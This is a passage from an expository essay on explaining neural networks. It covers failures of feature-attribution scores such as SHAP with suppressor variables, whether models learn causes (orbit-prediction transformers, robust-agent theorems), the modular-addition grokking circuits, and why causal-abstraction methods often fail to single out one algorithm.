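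Some networks have a short, true explanation that nobody can find. Cryptographers have designed functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. We could build a network that applies such a function to a long password and outputs "yes" only if the result equals a stored value. The explanation "it outputs 'yes' for this password" would be short and true, but nobody who lacked the password could complete it, even if they could read every weight. They could still explain that the network checks a password, so the missing explanation concerns only which input produces a "yes".

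### Are trained models compressible?

The remaining question is whether trained models are more like parity or more like coin tosses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a reason to hope that they are more like parity. It defines structure as compressibility. For example, the positions of a swinging pendulum would fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce them. The natural world has structure, and so do data that people collect from it. A model can do well on new examples only to the extent that it has picked up that structure. A model trained on random labels may memorise them, but it has nothing to generalise from. On this view, a network that generalises contains regularities that a good explanation can use.

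The counting argument supports part of this. Suppose a description of at most 10,000 bits gets 1% or more of all cases wrong. The chance that it gets a million randomly chosen examples all right is then at most 0.99^1,000,000, or about one in 2^14,500. There are fewer than 2^10,001 descriptions of this length, so it is extremely unlikely that any with such an error rate would get all million right. If a model with such a short description gets a million random training examples right, we can therefore be confident that it will get more than 99% of new ones right.

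This argument shows that models with short descriptions generalise, but a model could also generalise without having a short description. For example, a program could store every photograph it has seen and label each new one by copying the label of the most similar stored photograph. It might do well on new photographs, but its full description would include the entire collection. This program too has a simple abstraction ("it copies the label of the most similar photograph"), but for a large neural network, nobody knows in advance whether one exists.

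Being able to compress a model is also not enough to understand it. As the same paper notes, people do not generally understand a file better after zipping it, so explanations must be compressions that people can use. The paper also sets a higher standard than most of the theorems do, calling an explanation faithful only if both its intermediate steps and its outputs match the model's. A short formula could therefore reproduce a network's outputs exactly and still be unfaithful, if the network computes them differently. Suzuki and Wang can cover this case by counting the network's internal states as part of its output, but a complete explanation may then have to be much longer.

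The paper also argues that no general algorithm can find the best explanations for every model, dataset and purpose, because researchers always need some prior theory about what to look for, and what counts as a good explanation depends on what they want to do with it. An engineer who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can accept a rougher explanation than one who has to guarantee that the model is safe.

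Models might also rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*, which nobody could translate into terms that people understand. The weaker form of their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that people can understand most of what is important in the behaviour of such models, given enough time and good tools. They think research into the inner workings of networks can succeed only if this principle is true, but they present it as a conjecture and offer no arguments for it. Evidence for it would have to come from explanations that researchers find in trained models and test. If researchers search a model and find no explanation, it may contain alien concepts, or they may have started with the wrong theory of what to look for.

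## Experiments with known causes: what do models learn, and do explanations show it?

The objection that machine learning finds correlations and not causes depends on the data, unlike proofs about the length of explanations, which apply to any function. The objection is hard to test on real data because people seldom know for certain what caused what. Researchers have therefore made artificial datasets in which they choose the causes, so that they can compare a trained model, and people's explanations of it, with those causes.

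### Weighing trucks

Suppose a quarry wants to know how much stone each truck carries. Loads are 4 or 6 tonnes, empty trucks weigh 8 or 10 tonnes, and all four combinations are equally common. If Y is the load and N is the weight of the truck, the quarry can measure two things:

A = Y + N (the loaded truck)

B = N (the empty truck)

The best model is A − B, which always equals the load.

Both kinds of truck carry 4 tonnes half the time and 6 tonnes the other half, so the best guess from B alone is always 5 tonnes, with an average squared error of 1. A alone reduces the error to 0.5, since a loaded weight of 12 tonnes means a load of 4 and 16 means a load of 6, but 14 could mean either. Using both measurements reduces the error to zero, because when two trucks both weigh 14 tonnes loaded, the one that is heavier when empty carries less stone. An input like B, which is unrelated to the target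 but can be used by a model to cancel noise in another input, is called a *suppressor variable*.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use examples like this one to test the scores that feature attribution methods give inputs. They argue that most uses of these scores assume that a high-scoring input is statistically associated with the target. In the quarry's model, the weights on A and B are 1 and −1, so any method that bases its scores on the weights rates B as important as A.

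SHAP, one of the most popular methods, can do worse. It divides the difference between a model's output and its average output among the inputs, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. In the usual version, an input's score in a linear model is its weight times its distance from its average. Take a truck that weighs 10 tonnes empty and 14 tonnes loaded. The averages are 9 and 14, and the average load is 5:

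score of A = 1 × (14 − 14) = 0

score of B = −1 × (10 − 9) = −1

This truck carries one tonne less than average, and SHAP attributes the whole difference to the weight of the empty truck, which has nothing to do with how much stone trucks carry. Another version of SHAP accounts for correlation between the inputs, but it still attributes half of the difference to the empty truck's weight.

The score of an unrelated input can be even larger. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the two inputs share only part of their noise, and the best linear model weights them in the ratio

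w_B / w_A = −c × s_A / s_B

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the noise in inputs A and B, and c is the correlation between the two noises. If s_A is ten times s_B and c is 0.5, the unrelated input gets five times the weight of the informative one.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores that various methods give in such cases. Several methods give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the inputs are correlated, and keeping only the highest-ranked inputs does not generally solve the problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods performed poorly on artificial data for the same reason. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the affected methods.

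A common check on these methods does not catch the problem. Researchers remove or scramble the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If we shuffle the empty weights among the quarry's trucks, the model's average squared error rises from 0 to 2, so B's high score passes the check.

### Are the scores wrong?

B's score is misleading about the quarry but a reasonable description of the model. If a clerk types 11 instead of 10 for the empty weight, the model's output falls by a tonne. If the quarry instead puts the same load on a truck that really is a tonne heavier, A and B both rise by 1 and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues point out this second fact and question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. The two facts answer different what-if questions, and a single score cannot answer both.

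We cannot tell from the weights alone what B does in the model. Suppose A were a shop's income and B its costs, and the two varied independently. The model A − B would then compute the shop's profit, and B would be informative about that profit. Here the model combines two pieces of information, whereas in the quarry the same weights remove noise. We can tell these cases apart only if we know how the inputs are related in the data. The model is a single subtraction, so the difficulty has nothing to do with opacity. Haufe and colleagues find that it also affects the linear models that many researchers regard as interpretable without further explanation.

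A disease might depend on a patient's blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model might use age to judge whether a patient's pressure is unusually high. A doctor who saw a large score for age might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older people. Similarly, a hiring model may use gender to correct another input, such as a test that underrates women who do the job as well as men. A regulator who found that the model gives weight to gender might wrongly conclude that it penalises women.

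Some methods, such as Pattern, avoid giving scores to suppressors. Pattern measures how each input varies with the model's output. In the quarry, the output varies with A but not with B, so B scores zero. This correctly identifies which measurement is informative about the load on its own. But anyone who concluded from B's zero that the quarry could stop weighing empty trucks would ruin the model. Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can meet every need, and want researchers to define the question formally before designing a method to answer it.

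### Causes with low scores

Explanations can also give a low score to an important cause. In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) simulated 10,000 cases with eight inputs and one outcome, Y. When the inputs were independent and affected Y equally, every method gave the inputs roughly equal scores, as it should.

Vowels then simulated a more complicated set of causes. One input, X, affected Y through another input, D, so that raising X by 1 would raise Y by 2. The correlation between X and Y was 0.92. Another input, H, was an effect of Y and correlated with it almost perfectly. Vowels trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network on all eight inputs, and X did not appear important in any of them. H received almost all of the importance in the random forest's scores. If X were a treatable risk factor and H a symptom, doctors who followed these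 scores would ignore the cause and treat the symptom, which would not change Y.

X gets a low score because D already contains everything X could contribute to predicting Y. Heavy rain can flood a cellar by raising the river, but someone who knows the river's level can predict the flood without knowing how much rain fell. When Vowels removed H and D from the inputs, X became important to the regression and the neural network. The random forest's scores changed in ways that were hard to predict even for someone who knew the causes.

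A suppressor can have a high score despite having no association with the target, and X has a low score despite a strong association. So we cannot infer from a score whether an input is associated with the target, let alone whether it is a cause. Vowels attributes this to how regression works when inputs are related, not to a fault in the explanation methods, and recommends using such methods only to learn about the model. Researchers looking for associated variables can measure each one's association with the target directly. Those looking for causes can try algorithms that infer causal links from patterns of independence in the data. One such algorithm recovered most of the links in Vowels's simulation, but it put one in the wrong place and could not determine the direction of others.

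### What scores reveal about the model

Using scores only to learn about the model is safer, but it does not always work either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties often regarded as advantages. A method is *complete* if the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output on a baseline, a set of examples chosen for comparison. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

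The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's chance of repaying a loan from her income. She earns 50,000 and the baseline is a person who earns 20,000. The model gives her a 60% chance and the baseline person 40%, so a complete method must give her income a score of 0.2. She can't tell from this score whether earning more would help, because it would be 0.2 in any model with these two outputs. In one such model, the chance rises steadily with income, so earning more would help her. In another, the chance climbs to 80% at 40,000, falls to 60% at 50,000 and keeps falling, so earning more would hurt her.

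Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any score and for any behaviour near the applicant's own values. Their theorem concerns people who use scores to decide between two possibilities, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". For any rule they could use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose a rule has at least a 90% chance of concluding that more income helps for every model in which that is true. Then for some models in which more income hurts, the rule still has a chance of about 90% or more of concluding that it helps. Someone who ignored the scores and guessed at random could do as well.

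The proof's two main assumptions are that the baseline includes examples that are not close to the applicant, which is normally true, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near her and another way further away. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough.

This guarantee covers the worst case, which might not be typical of trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analysed the average case for a simple family of curves, and found that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them. They then ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, training ten networks on each. They found the right answers by making small changes to one feature at a time and recording the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at choosing which direction to change a feature and at identifying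 features that hardly mattered. Simpler methods such as LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models, where we can usually work back from a score to a weight. (This fails when an input is exactly average, like the loaded truck whose score was 0.) They also exempt questions about infinitesimal changes to an input, which the model's slope at that input answers reliably. Anyone can also run the model many times with different values and compare the outputs. This takes more computation than a single score, but for a clearly defined question it can work better than the more complicated methods.

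*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a related theorem about much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. Scores for whole groups of features can succeed where individual scores fail. Both limits apply to summarising a model with one number per feature, and they do not prevent us from finding out what the model does.

### Shortcuts

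Haufe and colleagues cite a study by Lapuschkin and colleagues of an image classifier that learned to recognise horses by a photographer's watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a popular dataset carried that watermark. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not in the situations where people want to use the model. Unlike a suppressor, it is correlated with the target in the training data. Ordinary training does not discourage shortcuts, because it rewards accurate predictions on the training examples regardless of which features the model uses.

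These cases support the premise that models learn correlations, but they count against the conclusion that such models cannot be explained. "It labelled the car a horse because of the tag" is a good explanation of the output. The researchers established it by intervention, adding the tag and finding that the label changed.

### Planets and forces

A model might also learn something deeper than the correlations it needs for prediction. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and planet and the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns this force.

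They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. The network, which had 109 million parameters, made excellent predictions. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had just repeated the planet's last position.

Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's law in the trained network by giving it new tasks with only a few examples, since a system's predictions from very little data should reveal its assumptions. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should treat two planets alike when their states (their masses, relative positions and relative velocities) are similar. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the right answer depended only on these quantities, trained a copy of the network on each,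 and compared the copies' predictions for new cases with those of a simple model that received the quantities directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also trained the network to predict the force on each planet. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could infer the size of the force from positions alone. The researchers therefore gave the network two true values of the force from each test system, which left only the changing distance to account for. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched the network's predictions. Newton's law is

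F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When a simple model received the masses and distances directly, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the test to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and later models may perform differently.

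In the board game Othello, networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained these networks to reconstruct the board, they often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The networks had apparently learned just enough about the board to determine which moves were legal. Learning to predict moves still helped a transformer learn to tell which player had more pieces. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

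### Why the network did not find Newton's law

The failure on orbits was partly due to how the researchers presented the data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol, so the network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the trained network had learned only a blurred map of space. The force depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map.

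Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simplified version of the task, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates. They also added a little noise to the positions during training so that the networks would learn to recover from their own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use. To find out what each network had learned, they checked how well a weighted sum of its internal activity could reproduce various quantities, with 1 meaning a perfect match:

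| Quantity | Network that uses 2 positions | Network that uses 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one given only two positions seems to calculate a force, as Newton did. The network with the long history also made more accurate predictions.

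The result for two positions is less impressive than it looks. For small time steps, Newton's law implies that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + force × a constant

Any network that predicts accurately and keeps track of all three positions therefore contains the force as a weighted sum, whether or not it calculates the force as a separate quantity. Only an intervention could show whether the network uses the force, as with the network that seemed to have learned chemistry. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for quantities researchers already know to look for.

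Still, the experiments suggest why a model may predict well without learning about causes. An ellipse is enough to predict an undisturbed orbit, and nothing disturbs the orbits in the training data. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law would still predict the planet's path correctly, but an ellipse fitted to its past positions would not. Training favours the law over the ellipse only if the data include changes of this kind, or if something about the network's design makes the ellipse harder to learn.

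### Agents that adapt to change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem about agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. Under certain conditions, an agent that copes well with enough changes must have learned about causes.

Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. It loses 1 point if it carries the umbrella and 4 if it gets wet, so it should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above a quarter. A low barometer reading normally goes with rain, and an agent that has learned only this correlation does well. Now suppose someone jams the barometer so that it always reads low, and the agent knows this. To keep doing well, the agent has to stop relying on the barometer. Its choices therefore show whether it treats the reading as a cause of rain or only as a sign of it.

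We can also find out what probabilities the agent's choices imply. Let p be the chance of rain under some change, and replace a known share q of the days with days on which it cannot rain. A good agent stops carrying the umbrella when

p(1 − q) = ¼

If it stops at q = ½, then p must be ½. We can work out which variables affect which others, and how strongly, by repeating this for many changes to many variables. Richens and Everitt's proof reconstructs a causal model from an agent's choices in a similar way.

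The theorem requires the agent to do well under a very wide range of changes, including changes to each relevant variable and random mixtures of such changes. The best way to act must depend on which changes occur, since the agent could otherwise ignore them. The agent's action also must not affect the other variables on which its success depends, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to cases where the action does have such effects. The theorem also excludes a few exceptional environments in which effects happen to cancel exactly. If the agent is good but not perfect, the causal model we can reconstruct is only approximate, and it covers only variables that affect the agent's success.

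In a sequel, *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that pursue goals with many steps. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with some unknown probability. We offer it a choice between two goals for its next 100 pushes: the door opens at most 60 times, or it opens more than 60 times. A capable robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. By changing the number 60 until its choice switches, we learn roughly how often the door opens. Our estimate becomes more precise if the robot can handle longer sequences of steps.

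This proof assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, that the number of states is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. An agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action need not have such a model. The proof also yields a weaker model than the earlier theorem, because the model predicts the results of the agent's own actions but does not distinguish between causes within the environment.

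The theorems are compatible with Vafa and colleagues' results. Their network never had to choose an action or deal with a disturbed orbit, and it adapted badly to new tasks. The premise that machine-learning models learn only correlations is therefore true of some models but cannot be true of all possible ones. Whether it is true of today's AI agents is an open question. They succeed at a wide variety of tasks, and the text they learn from describes many causes and the results of many experiments. But applying the 2024 theorem to them would require showing that they do well under all the relevant changes, and ordinary tests cover only a small part of these.

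Even when the theorem applies, it does not provide a way to read the causal model inside the agent. We reconstruct that model from the agent's choices, so it could be spread across the weights in a form that nobody recognises.

### From a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that we often lack evidence connecting a trained model to the phenomenon, and that this *link uncertainty*, rather than the model's opacity, is the main obstacle to learning about the world from it. She compares a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs with one whose developers claimed that it could tell people's sexual orientation from their faces. Both are deep networks and similarly opaque, but doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the first network can add to what they understand. There is no comparable evidence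 about faces, and the second network may be picking up differences in grooming or in how people pose for photographs.

The quarry example supports her view. The model A − B is completely transparent, but we can use it to explain anything about the trucks only because we know that a loaded truck weighs as much as the empty truck plus its load.

However, opacity can make it harder to know which link needs evidence. Dermatologists sometimes place a ruler next to a suspicious mole before they photograph it. If a network relied on the ruler, evidence about the appearance of moles would be irrelevant. To discover this, we would have to learn something about what the network responds to, but not necessarily understand its inner workings. Testing it on photographs with and without rulers might be enough.

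In *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (2023), Buijsman says that scientists can get causal explanations from machine learning when they build a model for causal inference, for instance to estimate the effect of a drug after specifying which other factors influence both the treatment and the recovery. The scientists supply the causal assumptions, and machine learning helps to estimate the size of the effects. Models trained only to predict cannot be used this way. Researchers can extract causal diagrams from them, but Buijsman expects these diagrams to contain mistakes, because a model can predict well while ignoring a hidden common cause or violating a law of physics. He regards the diagrams as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test.

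The objection that correlations do not explain therefore holds for explaining the world. If a model has learned only correlations, studying its weights or outputs will not reveal what causes a disease. But we can still explain the model. In the quarry, "it subtracts the empty weight from the loaded weight" completely explains what the model computes. We need to know something about trucks only if we also ask why training gave the empty weight a negative sign.

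## Experiments on small networks: can the algorithm inside be singled out?

The quarry's model has only one step, so the formula for its outputs also describes how it works. In a network with hidden layers, a formula can give the right outputs without describing how the network computes them. To find out how such networks reach their outputs, researchers examine the inner workings of small ones trained on tasks where the right answer is known for every input.

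The best-known example is a network that adds two whole numbers modulo 113, subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After much longer training, it began to get the others right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

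### Adding by rotation

Hours on a twelve-hour clock also add this way, starting again from zero at twelve. At nine o'clock the hour hand has turned 270° from the top. Five hours later it has turned another 150°, which makes 420°, the same position as 60°, or two o'clock.

Nanda and colleagues found that their network places each number on several dials of this kind, which turn at different speeds. One dial turns 14 × 360/113 degrees, or about 44.6°, for each unit. On this dial, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. These angles add up to 210.3°, which is the position of 37.

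The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it cannot simply add the angles. According to Nanda and colleagues, it uses a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 100 and 50, this gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) ≈ −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3°. A similar rule gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the position of the sum. The right answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 is only 3.2° away on this dial and scores 0.998. On another dial, which turns 111.5° per unit, the two are 172° apart and 45 scores −0.990. Adding the scores from both dials gives 2 for 37 and about 0.01 for 45. The network uses five dials, so a wrong answer that scores well on one scores badly on others.

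Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing dials from the network's calculations one at a time. There are 56 possible dials for the numbers from 0 to 112. Removing one of the five important dials made the network's predictions worse, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

### A rival way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that similar networks could add in another way. They changed the transformer's attention, which determines how much each part of the input counts, so that both numbers always counted equally. These networks also used dials, but seemed to average the two numbers' positions on each dial instead of multiplying sines and cosines.

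The average of the points for 100 and 50 lies at 105.1°, about 0.82 of the way from the centre of the dial to the edge. The numbers 37 and 0 have the same sum, and their average lies at 285.1°, about 0.26 of the way to the edge. These directions are opposite, so both averages lie on one line through the centre. Every pair with this sum has its average on that line, and each other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying which line the average is on, much like identifying a slice of pizza.

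Averaging works less well when two numbers are on opposite sides of a dial, because their average is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, and the network has to rely on its other dials. A network that averages should therefore be less confident about some pairs than others, depending on the difference between the two numbers, while a network that adds angles should not. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart, and found networks that fitted each description and others that seemed to use several methods at once.

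In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues argue that these are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number between 0 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each remainder leaves several possibilities, but only one number fits both. Similarly, each dial in the network roughly narrows down the answer, and together they determine it. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and deny that the two kinds of transformer contain different circuits.

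Everyone in this dispute accepts the broad explanation that the networks use dials and combine them. But in 2025 researchers still disagreed about how a network gets from two positions on a dial to one, even though its entire task fits into a table of 12,769 entries.

### Swapping values between runs

To settle such disputes, researchers need to define what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm rather than just give the same answers. Many use *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have matching effects. This follows Woodward's view that explanations show what would happen under interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. It compares deep networks to the weather or an economy,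 where a great many small variables affect one another and we need larger-scale ones to describe what is going on.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. We suspect that it adds the first two and then adds the third, and that a particular group of units holds the intermediate result, a + b. We run the network on 1, 2 and 4, and it outputs 7. Then we run it on 5, 3 and 2, for which a + b is 8, and record the activity of the group. Finally, we run it on 1, 2 and 4 again, but overwrite the group's activity with the recorded values. This is called an *interchange intervention*. In the algorithm, changing the intermediate result to 8 gives 8 + 4 = 12, so the network should output 12 if we are right. Other outputs would point to other explanations:

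| What the group of units holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 12 |
| b + c | 6 |
| a alone | 11 |
| the whole sum | 10 |
| nothing relevant | 7 |

We repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

As with the difference between the readings in the wind network, a variable is often spread over several units. Suppose the hidden layer has two units, P and Q:

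P = 2(a + b) + c

Q = (a + b) + 2c

output = (P + Q)/3

For the inputs 1, 2 and 4, P is 10 and Q is 11. For 5, 3 and 2, P is 18 and Q is 12. If we copy only P from the second run into the first, the output is 9⅔, which matches none of our explanations. But (2P − Q)/3 always equals a + b, the sum of the first two inputs. To change this sum to 8 while leaving c at 4, we set P to 20 and Q to 16, and the output is 12, which is 8 + 4. The network does add the first two numbers first, although no single unit holds the result.

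Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a trained network with this property. Given two pairs of objects, it had to output "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" if only one pair matches. Psychologists use the same task to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues could not find these two results in separate groups of units, but found them after a rotation, which mixes the units' values much as (2P − Q)/3 does.

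Interchange interventions can also rule algorithms out. In the network with P and Q, no mapping could make the hidden layer hold b + c, because we can recover only a + b and c from it. But sometimes we cannot single out one algorithm this way. Suppose instead that the hidden layer copies a, b and c, and the output unit adds them. If we change a + b to 8 and leave b and c alone, the output is 12, as it would be if the network added a and b first. If we change b + c to 5 and leave a and b alone, the output is 6, as it would be if the network added b and c first. Both algorithms pass the test for every pair of inputs, yet the network adds all three numbers at once.

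### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how often this happens. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit.

The researchers first deleted different combinations of units and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed the "exclusive or" function perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by choosing which levels of activity count as "yes". Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

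There can be so many readings because a unit's activity has no built-in cutoff between "yes" and "no". For example, a unit that adds the two inputs, each 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", has an activity of 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "yes", the unit computes "or", but if we count only 2, it computes "and". A reading fails only if it conflicts with what other units do. The "and" reading would fail if the only other unit in the layer also computed "and", because the output unit could not then distinguish one "yes" from none. In a layer with more units, more readings can survive.

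Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Exclusive or can be written as "at least one but not both", as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", or in dozens of other ways. They tested two algorithms and found 159 mappings from algorithm to network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

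They repeated the counts for many networks that computed various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians leave out networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

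The usual criteria could not single out one explanation, because every explanation that Méloux and colleagues counted met them. The circuits made no errors, the readings were consistent, and the mappings had perfect interchange accuracy. Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts did not leave just one either. The researchers also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favour of a completely different one. Páez feared that nobody could identify a network's weights, but in these experiments the researchers knew every weight and still could not identify the algorithm.

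However, the counts exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ only in one unimportant connection count as two, so the 45,543 readings represent fewer than 45,543 different ideas about how the network works. The exclusive-or function also has only four possible inputs, which gives researchers few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates.

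Méloux and colleagues found the same problem on a less simple task, when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each did those layers' part of the task. Even if we ignore trivial variations, two different algorithms passed the strictest test on the same small network.

### When every algorithm fits

Méloux and colleagues required different variables to be in different groups of units, and a rotation relaxes this requirement. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if researchers could use any mapping at all. They proved that a network then matches every algorithm that solves the same task, under five conditions:

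- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different internal states.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof in effect constructs a codebook. Since no layer loses information, we can work out from a layer's state which input produced it. The codebook can therefore list the value that any variable of the algorithm would have for that input, and the spare unit can store everything else. A swap creates a new combination of values, and the codebook assigns to it an internal state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. There are infinitely many such states, so an unused one is always available.

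The theorem does not apply to the network with units P and Q, because that network loses information. The inputs 1, 2, 4 and 2, 1, 4 give the same values of P and Q. But Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information, if we ignore rounding.

John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. He claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's steps. Others replied that a real computer must also respond correctly to interventions. The theorem is stronger than Searle's argument because the codebook passes that test too.

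A mapping can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings on real networks. One network, with three hidden layers of 16 units, learned the task with two pairs of objects to over 99% accuracy. When the mappings were rotations, the algorithm that compares each pair matched the early layers well but the last hidden layer much less well, which seemed to show where the network stores the comparisons. But when the researchers used a second neural network as a more flexible mapping, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly. A flexible mapping even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would be right about half the time.

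They then tested small language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and outputs the other name. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. Yet flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size.

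The theorem does not predict this last result, because an untrained model does not solve the task. The most likely explanation is that the mapping learned the task itself and used the model to store the names. In support of this, Sutter and colleagues found that the mappings had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. By contrast, linear mappings, which include rotations, came close to perfect accuracy on the largest model only as that model learned the task.

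Csordás and colleagues, whom Geiger and colleagues cite, found small networks that need a more flexible mapping than a linear one. These networks learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a pattern of activity indicated which symbol was stored, and the pattern's size indicated the symbol's position in the sequence. Sutter and colleagues call this problem a dilemma, because researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss what a network is doing, while those who allow any mapping will find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a point in between, and recommend deciding case by case.

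### Explanations that predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable mapping exists, however strange, because we can use such a mapping to control the network. But they think some true claims of this kind explain little.

One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs. It works out the final answer in a single step and has another unit that compares the first pair but affects nothing. With the right mapping, this circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But to change the result of the first comparison, we would have to rewrite the rule by which the circuit computes its answer. Most people would say the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues think this reaction is about what makes an explanation good.

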